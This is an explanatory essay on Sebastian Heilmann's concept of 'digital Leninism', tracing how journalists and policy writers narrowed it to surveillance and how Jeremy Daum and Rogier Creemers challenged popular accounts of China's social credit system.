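# Sebastian Heilmann's "digital Leninism": how the term spread and the critiques it drew

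## What Heilmann meant by "digital Leninism"

"Digital Leninism" is a term for communist party rule that uses big data and artificial intelligence to steer the economy and society. The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann introduced it in 2017 to describe what he saw taking shape in China under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader since 2012. Newspapers and policy writers soon adopted it, mostly as a name for surveillance. Some scholars of China responded that accounts circulating at the time overstated how unified and technically advanced the country's social credit system was. The dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing between Heilmann's own claims, the popular image of a single score for every Chinese citizen, and the cameras and databases of the Chinese police.

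Heilmann, born in 1965, became a professor at the University of Trier in 1999. From 2013 to 2018 he was the first head of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank. He made his name studying how China makes policy. In *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011), he and the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry examined why the Chinese Communist Party had outlived its counterparts in Eastern Europe. Their answer, as Perry gives it in The Wire China's *Elizabeth Perry on the Secrets to the CCP's Resilience*, was that the Party's success had less to do with its institutions than with a "kind of experimental ethos". The Party acquired much of this ethos after 1927, when it lost the cities and had to adapt to the countryside without a Soviet model to follow. In *Red Swan* (2018), Heilmann made a related argument about China's economic rise. By the time he turned to digital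 technology, he had long argued that outsiders underrate the Party's ability to adapt.

Leninism here means rule by one disciplined, hierarchical party that claims its knowledge gives it the right to direct state, economy and society. The China scholar Rogier Creemers (2017) explains in *Cyber-Leninism* that, in Leninist doctrine, the centre of the party possesses the truths needed for governing, so there is no higher standard by which anyone could judge it. Once the centre has settled on a line, "democratic centralism" leaves little room for loyal opposition. The remaining problem is mostly how to make local officials across a very large country do what the centre wants. Digital tools would appeal to such a party because leaders who think they already know what ought to happen have less use for debate than for prompt, detailed information about who is complying.

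The other ingredient is the social credit system, a set of government programmes that record whether people, firms and officials obey laws and meet obligations, and impose consequences based on those records. Trivium China's *Get ready for Digital Leninism* (2017) noted that the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a nationwide system in 2014. Observers expected it to cover the country by 2020. Heilmann began to use his term about halfway through the plan.

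### The first uses

USC's *Critical issues Confronting China Series* (2017), a notice for a Harvard lecture series, lists a talk by Heilmann on 22 March 2017 called "Leninism Upgraded: Restoration and Innovation Under Xi Jinping", but doesn't include the text. Joann Pittman's *Digital Leninism*, a ChinaSource blog post from shortly after the October 2017 Party congress, quotes a definition from a talk also called "Leninism Upgraded". In that talk, Heilmann said China was building digital Leninism "through new types of business and social regulation". As finance and communication moved online, he said, regulators aimed to give every market participant a social credit score through "a kind of big data-enabled rating system", to obtain regularly updated profiles of all companies and citizens. If he used those words at Harvard, the term dates from March 2017 at the latest.

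The earliest dated text is Heilmann's article for MERICS, "Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance", of 2 October 2017. The date comes from Fiskesjö's *Digital authoritarianism/Leninism* (2017), a message that pointed readers of an academic mailing list to the article two weeks later and remarked that "some" were now using the label. A blog post, Mike Norman Economics' *Sebastian Heilmann — Big Data reshapes China's approach to governance* (2017), reproduced the article's summary. The summary opens with "economic planning and societal control" and presents digital Leninism as a challenge to liberal market economies as well as to democratic political systems. Leng, in *In China, big data is watching you*, and Browne (2017), in a Wall Street Journal column, credit Heilmann with coining the term. The same year, Creemers used "cyber-Leninism" to describe how an older political culture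 had shaped the Chinese internet.

Both of these early statements put the economy first or joint first. Pittman had the definition in front of her, but she explained the term as a name for a "growing high-tech surveillance regime", which already left out the economic half.

### From data to self-discipline

Heilmann's fullest account is *The Dangers of Herd Life*, an essay published in the January/February 2020 issue of Berlin Policy Journal, after he had left MERICS. It is a polemic in eight numbered theses that makes a causal argument through the metaphor of a herd. In the metaphor, the Party's leaders are wise herdsmen. Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are "junior herdsmen", free to look for new pasture as long as they never question the hierarchy. Internet regulators, security agencies and state-run cloud companies are the dogs.

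In Heilmann's account, digital Leninism begins with data collection. Recognition software identifies people in public spaces by face, voice and gait, while smartphones supply a constant stream of data on movements, communications and purchases. Private firms hold much of this data, and Heilmann writes that they "must pass on unlimited quantities of data to state bodies". He cites no law or case to support this, although much of the rest of his account depends on it. A state that gets the records late or incomplete has a much weaker tool of control. Creemers's *Disrupting the Chinese state* describes the relationship more loosely, as an increasing "symbiosis" between the large internet companies and the political sphere, which leaves room for bargaining as well as command.

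The data feed into ratings. Every person and organisation, including official bodies, generates a constantly updated record that the authorities can use to evaluate conduct. Including official bodies directly addresses the Leninist problem of discipline, because it puts the officials who ought to enforce the centre's will under the same surveillance as everyone else. Ratings also displace older grounds for trust, such as personal dealings, contracts and law. In Heilmann's examples, people consult a scoring app before they meet a stranger or hire a delivery company, and many of them welcome the convenience.

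Incentives and penalties then push people to behave as the Party wants. Heilmann thinks the Party is after something deeper than compliance. He cites the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's scheme for letting a single overseer watch many people. They can never tell whether he is watching, so they behave as if he were. Heilmann calls the Chinese equivalent "preemptive obedience". Eventually, he writes, people would internalise the rules so completely that they stopped noticing the control. Society would shun rule-breakers without officials taking part, and the state would need almost no police.

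These last two ideas are in tension. A panopticon works on people who know they are visible, but someone who no longer perceives the control has no reason to feel watched. The ideas could describe stages, with fear first and habit later, though Heilmann does not say so explicitly. The question matters because the later stage would distinguish digital Leninism from an efficient police state.

His comparisons with Orwell changed along the same lines. In his early 2018 interview with Leng, he focused on the technology, saying that social credit went beyond the vision of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* "because it's a daily update, something that constantly moves with you". In the 2020 essay, he rejected "Big Brother" as an inadequate metaphor because the control he now had in mind would operate from within society rather than from above.

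### The economic half

The old case against central planning is that planners lack the information carried by market prices. Prices reflect what is scarce and what buyers will pay for, and without them a planning board will mismanage an economy even with the best intentions. *Algorithmic realism* treats this as the central technical objection to socialism and holds that it weakens as computing power grows. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has taken a similar view. Leonard, in *The Illusion of Freedom in the Digital Age*, quotes his belief that in the coming decades "the planned economy will get bigger and bigger".

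Heilmann joined this idea to Leninism. He wrote in 2020 that AI can find patterns and deviations in huge quantities of data and regulate from the centre without active human participation. It would therefore make possible the "centralized planning, control, and programming of economy and society" that early twentieth-century revolutionaries had wanted but failed to build. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's description of AI as "communist".

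Heilmann does not address an objection that follows from the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much economic knowledge is local and fleeting and comes to light only as people buy, sell and compete. On that view, a planner with perfect records of every past transaction would still lack the knowledge he needed. The 2017 definition also concerned rating firms, which is a different activity from planning production. With a current profile of every company, regulators might well see sooner which ones break the rules or fail to pay their debts, but they could not use the profiles to work out how much steel the country needs.

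MERICS's *Facing up to China's state-led tech revolution*, an essay that grew out of *Red Swan* and first ran in the Nikkei Asian Review on 2 May 2018, makes a more careful version of the economic argument. It is about innovation and barely discusses Soviet-style planning. It argues that China's internet companies, though private, owe much of their growth to firm state direction. Two years earlier, many China watchers had expected Xi's political tightening to stifle innovation. According to the essay, it had not done so yet, and the discipline and obedience of a Leninist party had turned out to be "a tight fit" with the technologies those companies were building.

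Heilmann argues that in China the government, technology companies, financiers and consumers all push for centralised data collection or at least put up with it, whereas in democracies concerns about privacy, transparency and competition keep data dispersed. He writes that the Chinese arrangement "may turn out to have a systemic advantage", and that policy the centre directs with the help of large-scale data processing "could have an edge". The essay closes with a warning that democracies could lose the contest if they fail to recover their ability to solve problems.

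One passage in the MERICS essay fits poorly with Heilmann's earlier work, which explained China's rise by experimentation. He repeats that explanation in the essay, crediting initiatives from below with raising productivity. He then contrasts Deng Xiaoping, who allowed them, with Xi, whose leadership concentrates on "optimizing what it is putting inside the box". If experimentation made China adaptable, ending it should make the country less so. Heilmann could reply that the central government now gets from data the feedback it used to get from local trials, without giving anyone else the initiative. He does not quite say this in the essay, and without some such argument his case for a lasting Chinese advantage looks weak.

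Dimitar Gueorguiev, who wrote *Retrofitting Leninism*, comes closer to taking the step. He writes, as quoted in Noema's *China's Inclusive Authoritarianism*, that China's leaders believe they now have the tools to manage "ever more complexity by deepening control through connectivity". He also calls digital control repressive in a security sense and progressive in a socialist one, which is close to Heilmann's pairing of society and economy. He is describing the leaders' beliefs, however, and they may be wrong about their tools.

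### What existed, what the Party wanted, what might follow

Heilmann moves between present facts, intentions and forecasts without much warning, most clearly when he discusses social credit. In the 2017 definition, regulators "aim at compiling" scores, which is an intention. Leng's article describes a platform that already "generates ratings for each Chinese citizen, business and authority", though those are the reporter's words, and the article also says that the system would not be in place nationwide until 2020. In the essay of May 2018, the system "rates the trustworthiness of citizens, companies and institutions", with effects on loans, flights and trains. By 2020, trustworthiness in China "emerges from the data streams", as if personal judgement no longer played a part. Within three years Heilmann had gone from describing an aim to describing an accomplished fact, and neither essay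 offers evidence to account for the change.

Some of Heilmann's other claims about the present are less ambitious. Cameras that recognise faces and phones that record payments plainly existed. He also reports that at least 18 countries had deployed Chinese surveillance techniques for public spaces and online communication. His claim that companies have a standing obligation to give the state unlimited data is by far the least secure of his claims about the present.

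Heilmann marks the Party's intentions more clearly, with phrases such as "if the planners in Beijing have their way". These intentions include the society that polices itself and the "New Human Being", an old revolutionary dream of people whose conduct has permanently changed to fit the rulers' aims. He sees that dream behind the social credit system. He infers this from Leninist doctrine and quotes no planning document, so the Berlin Policy Journal essay is better evidence of how he understood the Party than of what its officials had decided to do.

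Heilmann's boldest prediction is that AI, after a period of testing, will be able to function without "the deficient human organization of a communist party", and that China could then install its model of social order in countries that have no such party. This is an odd conclusion for a theory of Leninism, since the disciplined party is what made the system Leninist. He also writes that if China proves the stronger economic and technological system, with an economy possibly twice the size of the American one by 2050, its view of society may prevail well beyond its borders. He even allows that Chinese-designed systems might bring peace, wellbeing and environmental sustainability to a crowded planet, while sacrificing freedom.

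Heilmann expresses his own doubts in a few sentences near the end. He writes that it is "not at all certain" that the planners can impose conformity without resistance. He calls the large technical systems on which digital Leninism depends "highly vulnerable" but does not say to what; he could mean attack, breakdown or bad data. People's real reactions might also stay hidden until surveillance reached the most mundane parts of life and left no way out. These doubts bear on nearly all of his earlier theses, but he does not account for them there, and one thesis is headed "AI is a perfect instrument in the hands of a communist party". He raises the doubts chiefly to warn Europeans against relying on them. The Party's capacity to learn had startled outsiders before, so he wanted Europe to separate its digital systems from China's even at an economic cost, and to restrain the American platforms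 as well.

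## How journalists and policy writers took up the idea

The British weekly The Economist described what many readers now associate with digital Leninism before the term appeared in print. Its long briefing on social credit from December 2016, *China invents the digital totalitarian state*, doesn't mention Heilmann or use his phrase. A shorter companion piece, *China's digital dictatorship*, reported that some Chinese officials were betting on "a new form of digital dictatorship" to keep the Party in control.

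The briefing's headline presents the digital totalitarian state as something that already exists, but the text makes it conditional. The databases, the surveillance and the punishments existed, and China would become such a state only "if and when" the government joined them together. The writers thought the government had not yet decided whether it mainly wanted to catch crooks or to go "the full Big Brother". They expected errors in the data, as in big databases everywhere, and doubted the tools for analysing it, since Western intelligence agencies had turned up too many innocent people when they used data mining to look for individual terrorists.

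The briefing's main example of a score for everyday conduct comes from Suining, a county in Jiangsu province. In 2010 the county government began to award residents points for good behaviour and to deduct them for offences that ranged from minor traffic violations to "illegally petitioning higher authorities for help". High scorers could jump the queue for public housing. A news report of October 2016, *Social credit system relies on big data*, adds that a national honour earned 100 points and that the county sorted people into grades from A to D, denying the D group official jobs and support. The data were patchy and residents were angry. China Youth Daily, a state-owned newspaper, objected that people should rate government employees, not the reverse. Another state-run paper compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates that Japan issued during its wartime occupation. The county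 partly backed down, later telling state media that it had dropped the grades but still recorded scores, so The Economist's word "failure" is a little too strong.

The Economist had stronger evidence when it described the courts' blacklist of people and companies that had defied a judgment. A blacklist is an official list of those who have broken particular rules, and it does not score them. This one held 3.1 million defaulters at the end of 2015. Dozens of government and Party bodies could add their own restrictions, an arrangement called joint punishment, and by August 2016 the authorities had blocked defaulters from buying airline tickets about 5 million times. Guidelines issued that year mentioned conduct that "undermines the normal social order", which could cover dissent, and The Economist thought the wording might let the state merge its many databases. "At worst", it wrote, the project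 could become a panopticon.

The briefing also repeats a version of Heilmann's least well-supported claim, that companies must give the state unlimited data. The Economist at least names a legal basis. It interprets China's laws on national security and cyber-security as giving the state access to all personal data, and says firms such as Alibaba and Tencent "routinely obey government demands". But answering demands is different from supplying a continuous feed, which the constantly updated ratings Heilmann described would need.

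*The Global Age of Algorithm*, published in the Made in China Journal, called The Economist the "most hyperbolic" of the outlets covering social credit. That is fair to the headlines but rather harsh on the article itself. Still, even someone who reads the whole article can lose its qualifications. In a Spanish summary, *Big data, meet Big Brother*, Garcìa Veiga (2017) kept the Suining failure and the closing conditional. But The Economist had seen "early signs" that China was starting on the world's most ambitious experiment in digital social control, and he opened by describing the experiment as already under way.

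### Browne's column and the narrowing of the term

Browne's Wall Street Journal column of autumn 2017 stayed closest to Heilmann's interest in the economy among the early articles that used his term. Browne starts with the failures of central planning, including a Soviet chandelier quota set in tons, which resulted in chandeliers too heavy to hang. He argues that Xi hopes to correct such errors with big data and AI. Sensors and cameras would monitor robots and driverless vehicles, and technicians would compare their performance with industrial goals. Regulators would use company data to track credit flows, investment and fraud in real time. Algorithms would "supposedly" use this information to adjust economic policy and prevent speculative bubbles.

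Browne describes a plan and gives no example of an economic decision that officials had made this way. He also doubted the plan, because officials might collect far more data than they could analyse, and they might overreach. Regulators were already pressing the largest technology companies to hand over 1% stakes along with decision-making powers, which could discourage their founders. Browne also notes that the market sets most Chinese prices and that the shortages typical of planned economies are over. This makes the planners' job easier, because they can use market prices, which Soviet planners lacked. It also makes the project much less like the old idea of a planned economy, since officials who steer credit in a market economy do roughly what central bankers and regulators do elsewhere, with better data and more power.

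He was less cautious about social credit. He wrote that the system "will collect data on all citizens", including their social-media posts, and rate their trustworthiness. This part of the column resembled other coverage, and the term soon narrowed to social credit. In December 2017 Trivium China, a newsletter on Chinese policy, ran an item about Mara Hvistendahl's Wired article on social credit under the heading "Get ready for Digital Leninism".

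Other writers gave similar accounts without using the term. Leonard, the director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, wrote after the 2017 Party congress that observers saw Xi building an "information-age dictatorship". In his account, more than 170 million face-recognition cameras track citizens' every step, and surveillance data flow into a social credit "data bank". He linked police surveillance to social credit without giving evidence that the cameras supplied the credit records.

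Heilmann did little to stop journalists and policy writers from narrowing the idea. In his early 2018 interview with Leng, he said social credit was a new way of regulating the economy and market as well as society, but he also called it "a perfect kind of control mechanism".

Some journalism was more careful. MIT Technology Review's *Who needs democracy when you have data?* (2018) reported that, as far as anyone knew, there was "no single master blueprint" linking technology and government in China. It listed the 2014 social credit plan, the cybersecurity law, local and commercial experiments, "smart city" schemes and the policing of Xinjiang as separate initiatives with a common strategy of gathering data about people and companies, then using it to make decisions and to reward or punish. This account is compatible with Heilmann's argument, because a Leninist party can pursue one aim through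 many uncoordinated programmes, but it is much harder to reconcile with the idea of a single citizen score.

### Strittmatter's book

Kai Strittmatter, who spent many years in Beijing for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, wrote the book that did most to bring the idea to general readers. It came out in German in 2018 as *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* ("the reinvention of dictatorship") and in English the next year as *We Have Been Harmonised*, after a Chinese euphemism for censorship. Strittmatter did not coin "digital Leninism", which was already a year old when the book first appeared, but readers who met the term in connection with his book could easily think he had.

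He argues that the Party once feared the internet but now embraces it. John Lanchester, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2019, quotes its claim that the Party believes big data and AI will give it "steering mechanisms" to catapult the economy forward and make its own apparatus crisis-proof. The next sentence adds that the Party also intends to create the most perfect surveillance state in history. The book covers the economic half of the idea but focuses on surveillance and obedience. The German edition has a chapter on how the Party uses AI to give its rule an "update", and another, "The New Man", on how big data and social credit are supposed to produce well-behaved subjects.

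For the AI chapter, Strittmatter visited the companies. The China Project's *Our future tech dystopia begins in China*, a review from November 2020, recounts what he heard there. The marketing director of Megvii, which makes face-recognition software, told him, "we want to give the city eyes". At SenseTime, a rival, he was told that the firm's system could predict when crowds were about to gather and would flag anyone walking against the flow as abnormal. These accounts are good evidence of what the companies were selling and what police forces wanted to buy, but weak evidence of how well the products worked, since a marketing director has every reason to describe the product at its best.

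Some of the book's material on the Party itself is closer to Heilmann's Leninism than the crowd cameras are, because it shows the organisation using digital tools on its own ranks, as a Leninist party would. Party members had to download an app for studying Xi's thought that records every minute they spend on it. The Communist Youth League uploaded its members' phone data to a "Smart Red Cloud", which tracked what cadres did and whom they knew in order to predict "their future ideas and behavior". It may not be possible to predict a cadre's ideas from his phone.

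In getAbstract's 2019 interview *We Can No Longer Afford the Naivety When It Comes to China*, Strittmatter said that regions were testing different social credit systems and that there might never be a uniform national model, but he then treated three separate schemes as one. He first described Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province where residents start with 1,000 points. In the same answer he moved on to Sesame Credit, a voluntary commercial scoring and loyalty scheme linked to Alibaba, whose engineers had said that young men who regularly buy nappies look more trustworthy than late-night gamers. Asked about punishment, he said that people were on the Supreme Court's blacklist of debtors "due to an insufficient ranking", which implied that a shopper's score could stop them from boarding a train. The Economist had explained three years earlier that people were on that list because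 they had disobeyed a court.

Each of the parts was real, and some were harsh. In Rongcheng, Strittmatter heard that anyone who petitioned a government department would drop to the lowest category, with consequences for credit, transport and schooling. An adviser to the social credit scheme, a professor at Peking University, told him that a central national database could be "dangerous" for privacy. Such doubt about the system's central component suggests that the national system was not finished.

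Strittmatter's deeper claim, that surveillance leads people to censor themselves, depends much less on whether the technology works. He told NPR it was unclear whether the government could use face recognition as it claimed, but said this "doesn't even matter" because people who believe the claim police themselves. Lanchester likewise concluded that the system "doesn't need to work in order to work", although he cites error rates of up to 15% for face recognition.

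This is a good argument about deterrence, but if the control works through belief, the evidence for it has to come from what Chinese people believe and do, a difficulty neither man dwells on. A tour of camera companies cannot supply that evidence. Strittmatter has some, from a Beijing teacher who told him that his technically skilled students got around the censorship only to follow celebrities. That is evidence of indifference to foreign news, though, which people can feel without fearing a camera.

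Lanchester also saw that the argument applies only to surveillance. The Party has always relied on signs of public discontent to learn where the next problem will come from, and it hoped AI would detect them. The technology has to work for that purpose and for economic planning, because a planner with bad figures makes bad decisions whatever the public believes. A bluff can therefore support at most half of Heilmann's theory.

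Strittmatter may also have influenced Heilmann. Strittmatter's chapter on the "New Man" and his remarks about citizens who police themselves predate Heilmann's 2020 essay, in which a "New Human Being" needs almost no police. Both men drew on an old revolutionary idea, so neither necessarily took it from the other. But by 2020 Heilmann's account had become more like the popular one.

Strittmatter's book won getAbstract's international award for 2019. In an Observer review titled *Networked totalitarianism*, John Naughton judged it the most accessible and best informed account to date of China's shift from authoritarianism to totalitarianism. Descriptions of the book differed on how far China had gone. MERICS, in its profile of Strittmatter, says the book covers the state's "quest to perfect dictatorship". The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, advertised it for a 2021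 event as a close look at "digital Leninism" that explained how the Party "has perfected techno-tyranny". Hudson put Heilmann's phrase in quotation marks but did not mention him.

### Policy uses

Vice President Mike Pence had already raised social credit at Hudson before that event. In a speech there on 4 October 2018, he said that China's rulers aimed by 2020 to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". He called it the "Social Credit Score" and did not mention digital Leninism. He was accurate enough in describing the system as an aim, but a score was only one of the things officials were trying out, and most punishments came through blacklists, which did not use scores.

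Specialists wrote in similar terms. Xiao Qiang, in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, a 2019 essay for the Journal of Democracy, described authorities "working to integrate" many kinds of information into a nationwide system that "would assess the conduct of every person in the country". Like Pence, he was describing a future system. His assumption that a single system would cover every person has to be tested against later evidence. In Britain, RUSI's *Social credit is just one part of China's new state control* (2018), which first ran in The Spectator, starts with the dang'an, the paper file that once followed each citizen through work and marriage. It describes a far more capable successor, then still under construction, that would link all kinds of information to a personal ID number.

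By 2021, people were using the term without crediting Heilmann. In *China and Big Tech*, a Financial Times feature published that year by James Kynge and Sun Yu, Andrew Gilholm of the consultancy Control Risks said that people had called the Chinese approach "digital Leninism or techno-authoritarianism", as if the two names meant the same thing. But he added that it was "not only about the big brother stuff". He said Beijing could use digital administration instead of elections to rein in corrupt local officials, and data instead of privatisation to increase competition. Without naming Heilmann, he described the two elements that most users of the phrase had dropped: discipline within the state and management of the economy.

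Attribution became unreliable among scholars too. The political scientist Nele Noesselt, writing in German in 2022, credits "digital Leninism" to a 2019 work by Ito. She mentions it as one of the fears that social credit arouses and warns against treating the system purely as an instrument of control. Heilmann had expressed a partly similar view in his 2017 texts.

Newer policy writing often uses other names for the subject. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025) describes technologies that help autocrats "to stifle dissent". That label applies to any autocrat with enough data, so it no longer refers specifically to a Leninist party or a planned economy.

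### Planning without the name

While the term was coming to mean surveillance, writers continued to debate economic planning without using it. The Economist returned to the subject at the end of 2019 with an essay on whether technology could plan economies and destroy democracy. Wladawsky-Berger (2020), who writes about technology and business, quotes its conclusion that nothing about the new machines means efficient planning is possible "in the near term, or perhaps ever". According to the essay, markets and democracies even out human error, while planned dictatorships amplify it.

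The essay drew on the American political scientist Henry Farrell, who argues that machine learning can make a planner's existing mistakes worse. This differs from the objection of Hayek's followers, who say that the planner lacks knowledge. If police already watch one group more closely than others, they arrest more of its members, the arrests enter the data, and a system trained on those data recommends watching the group still more closely. In a democracy, the people being watched can complain, sue or vote, and somebody may notice the loop. An autocracy has weaker means of correction, and the system's apparent objectivity could weaken them further. If Farrell is right, the combination of Leninism and AI that Heilmann considered a "tight fit" would be bad for the Party itself.

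Gueorguiev, whom Kynge and Sun also interviewed, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that digital technology has let the Party overcome its difficulty getting information, so it reads public opinion better, makes fewer policy mistakes and manages its bureaucracy more effectively. He and Farrell could both be partly right. A government may quickly learn that people are angry about a polluted river but never learn that its model of who is dangerous is wrong, because few people will risk saying so.

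Asia Society's *Data Could Let Xi Loosen Grip on China's Economy but Keep Control* offers a more modest version of the planning idea, in which data would let the state interfere less often rather than program the economy. With better data, Beijing could spot problems early and correct them with targeted measures instead of the blanket controls that had stifled property and after-school tutoring.

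*China is building an entire empire on data* (The Economist, 2025) reported that China's ultimate goal appeared to be an integrated "national data ocean" covering industry and the state as well as consumers, and that a new digital ID might "one day" act as a panopticon. More than eight years earlier, The Economist had written that it remained only to join the pieces together, but the central government was still working on this in 2025. In June of that year, the State Council issued rules to compel all levels of government to share their data.

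## What Jeremy Daum and Rogier Creemers objected to

Jeremy Daum and Rogier Creemers both thought that much of the reporting on social credit described a system that did not exist. Daum studies criminal procedure at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and founded the website China Law Translate, which publishes English translations of Chinese laws. He began a series of blog posts on social credit in January 2017, a few weeks after The Economist's briefing and nine months before Heilmann's MERICS article. Creemers, who wrote *Cyber-Leninism*, teaches the law and governance of China at Leiden University.

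They reached that view by reading plans, laws and regulations. In the MERICS interview *The social credit system*, Creemers complained that scholars often dismiss Party documents as propaganda. He thought the way the Party communicates with its nearly 90 million members reveals a great deal about its aims, provided one also asks who wrote a text and where its terms came from. Daum once extracted from the 2014 plan only what it required officials to do, which still came to 11 pages. This method works well for establishing what officials have the authority to do, but less well for detecting when they ignore the rules.

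Neither man mentions Heilmann or "digital Leninism" in his main accounts of social credit. Daum's examples of error include an article in Wired and Vice President Pence's speech. In *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, Creemers (2020) criticizes Samantha Power, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, for saying that China was using AI to turn people's movements, purchases, social media posts and religion into a continually updated score. He calls this story "largely wrong, both in concept and in detail". Heilmann had made similar claims about constantly updated ratings and about company data flowing to the state, so the criticism also applies to him, though much less to his argument about economic planning.

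### One debtor and the court's list

If a court orders a factory owner to pay a supplier, and he has the money but doesn't pay, the court's enforcement division rules that he has failed to meet his obligation, as Daum explains in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018). That ruling can put him on the Supreme People's Court's list of judgment defaulters. The list is for people who can comply but refuse, so a debtor who has no money should not be on it.

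Other agencies then join in the punishment, under memoranda they have signed with one another. In *Social credit overview*, Daum (2018) counted 37 such agreements on joint punishment or reward. The broadest is the one for the court's list, under which more than 40 agencies supply information or impose penalties. The factory owner can't fly or take the better trains, because airlines and railway companies check his identity number against the list. He also can't stay in expensive hotels or send his children to private school, and he will struggle to get a loan or certain jobs. If the debtor is a company, the court can restrict its boss in the same way. Some places also shame defaulters publicly. In one, callers hear a recorded warning before the defaulter picks up.

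The factory owner gets off the list by paying, or by showing that he has already paid or cannot pay. Daum therefore described the restrictions as coercive rather than punitive. But he acknowledged that people had trouble finding out why they were on the list or how to leave it. Chinese lawyers were also arguing about whether joint punishment was legal, since it was unclear what entitled the aviation authority to stop someone from flying because of a court debt.

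The penalties can also make debtors less likely to pay by keeping them out of work. Fortune (2019) described a defaulter named Kong, whose listing put off employers and made borrowing impossible. Daum made the same objection to American states that suspend debtors' driving licences.

China's courts had blacklisted more than 14.5 million people, about 1% of the population, by 9 July 2019, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019), citing the Supreme People's Court. The courts had also stopped defaulters from buying about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets. These figures count refusals, so one person can appear in them many times. Another official report, cited by Fortune, gave totals of 17 million flights and 5 million high-speed train trips at the end of 2018. An increase of ten million flights in about six months, with hardly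 any change for trains, suggests that the two bodies counted differently. On either count, the government had restricted the travel of a great many people without needing artificial intelligence.

### What Creemers found

Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, concluded that social credit was an "ecosystem of initiatives" with a similar underlying logic rather than an integrated machine for social control. DigiChina's *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems—So Far* (2018), a summary adapted from his posts, describes these initiatives. Central government departments ran over a dozen blacklists, local governments ran trials, some of which ranked people, and private companies ran their own schemes. All were based on the idea that people and businesses behave better when their conduct has consequences.

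He found no artificial intelligence in the government's system and no attempt to predict people's behaviour. Most of the information came from digitised government records. The one automated function he could document flagged anybody who appeared on at least three agencies' warning lists. His 2020 report adds that a national catalogue from 2016 had about 400 categories of information, including overdue library books but not Party membership. Some localities still compiled their information by hand on paper.

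About 80% of those categories concerned businesses. In 2019 the government also introduced a general rating that sorted 33 million companies into four classes, from excellent to poor. Companies in the lowest class faced special scrutiny. In his 2017 definition, Heilmann had predicted ratings for both companies and citizens, and he was much closer to the truth about companies. Even for companies, though, more specific ratings for each industry or place replaced the general one.

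Creemers also argued that social credit was mainly about compliance with ordinary laws. The state planning agency and the central bank led the work, while the police and propaganda authorities had supporting roles. He said the government already had "much more targeted and scary tools" against separatism or subversion. This is a good reason not to confuse social credit with the policing of Xinjiang, but it doesn't make social credit politically harmless. As Daum pointed out in posts excerpted in China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018), China punishes some kinds of speech by law, and a system that strengthens enforcement of all laws will strengthen enforcement of those too.

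Both men's objections may weaken as crude tools improve. Creemers allowed for this in 2018, when he noted that the government did intend to use big data and AI. By the end of 2020, he had a reason to doubt that it would go very far. He wrote in *How Orwellian Is China's Social Credit System?* that Chinese authorities want technology to augment human decisions and fear that self-learning algorithms could become uncontrollable and erode the Party's authority. Heilmann's boldest prediction was that AI could eventually do without the Party's human organisation. If Creemers is right, the Party would try hard to prevent that.

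Creemers's argument is more convincing for final decisions than for the work that leads up to them. An official who approves a machine's list of suspects still formally makes the decision, but may be leaving most of the judgment to the machine. The Covid health codes of 2020 went further by calculating who had to quarantine. These phone apps combined users' answers with government data and tracked where people went. They had no link to social credit, but Creemers thought they showed how its methods could merge with surveillance, and he called fears of such a merger "legitimate".

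### Scores and Sesame Credit

Daum found no mention of a personal score in the 2014 plan or in any other high-level document on social credit. He also doubted that a universal score would be useful to anyone. Banks want to know who repays loans, and diners want to know whether a kitchen is clean. Diners couldn't judge a restaurant's hygiene from an "A" on its wall if the grade averaged several cases of food poisoning with the chef's visits to his grandmother. This argument is strong if a government wants useful information, but weaker if it wants to reward good citizens in general, which is roughly what Suining county had tried to do with its points.

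Both critics traced much of the confusion to Sesame Credit. In 2015 the central bank let eight companies develop credit ratings, partly to reach the many people with no borrowing history. One was Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, whose Sesame Credit used machine learning to score users between 350 and 950, based on their identity information, their friends' scores, their record on the platform, how much they spent and how widely they used Ant's payment app. High scorers got perks such as hotel stays without a deposit, and low scorers faced no penalty beyond missing these perks. Sesame later denied that what people bought affected their scores, contradicting the executive who had talked about nappies and computer games.

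Many journalists mistook Sesame Credit for a pilot of the government's system. The central bank refused all eight companies a permanent licence, mainly because of conflicts of interest. In 2018 it set up a joint company, Baihang, in which each of the eight held 8%. It expected them to pool their data there, but Ant and Tencent refused.

That refusal is some of the best evidence against Heilmann's claim that companies must pass unlimited data to the state. The central bank wanted financial data from two of China's largest technology firms and, at the end of 2020, still didn't have it. New draft rules would have forced the companies to share it. On the other side, Creemers cites a New York Times report that Alipay's health app sent users' locations to an outside server through a function whose name referred to the police, so the police may well get data that the central bank can't. In the MERICS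 interview, Creemers said that outsiders without their own intelligence service could not establish how much data Ant gave the government. Heilmann's claim still looks too strong as a statement about all company data.

### Penalties and the law

Daum's other main objection was that social credit punished people for breaking existing legal obligations, not for being bad citizens in some general sense. A company that sells tainted food may end up on the food regulator's blacklist, and other agencies may then hold the listing against it when it applies for a permit or government contract. Social credit added these new penalties for breaching an existing duty to sell safe food.

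Daum went too far in dismissing the local points schemes as moral education with small prizes and no real punishments. According to the DigiChina summary, a bad status in Rongcheng could mean exclusion from government jobs and contracts. In a 2020 report, Creemers described a scheme under development in Zhejiang province that would suspend welfare payments for people in the second-lowest grade. Zhejiang also planned to punish "malicious, frequent job-hoppers", who had broken no law. Daum's account fits the national rules better than it fits what some local officials were trying to do.

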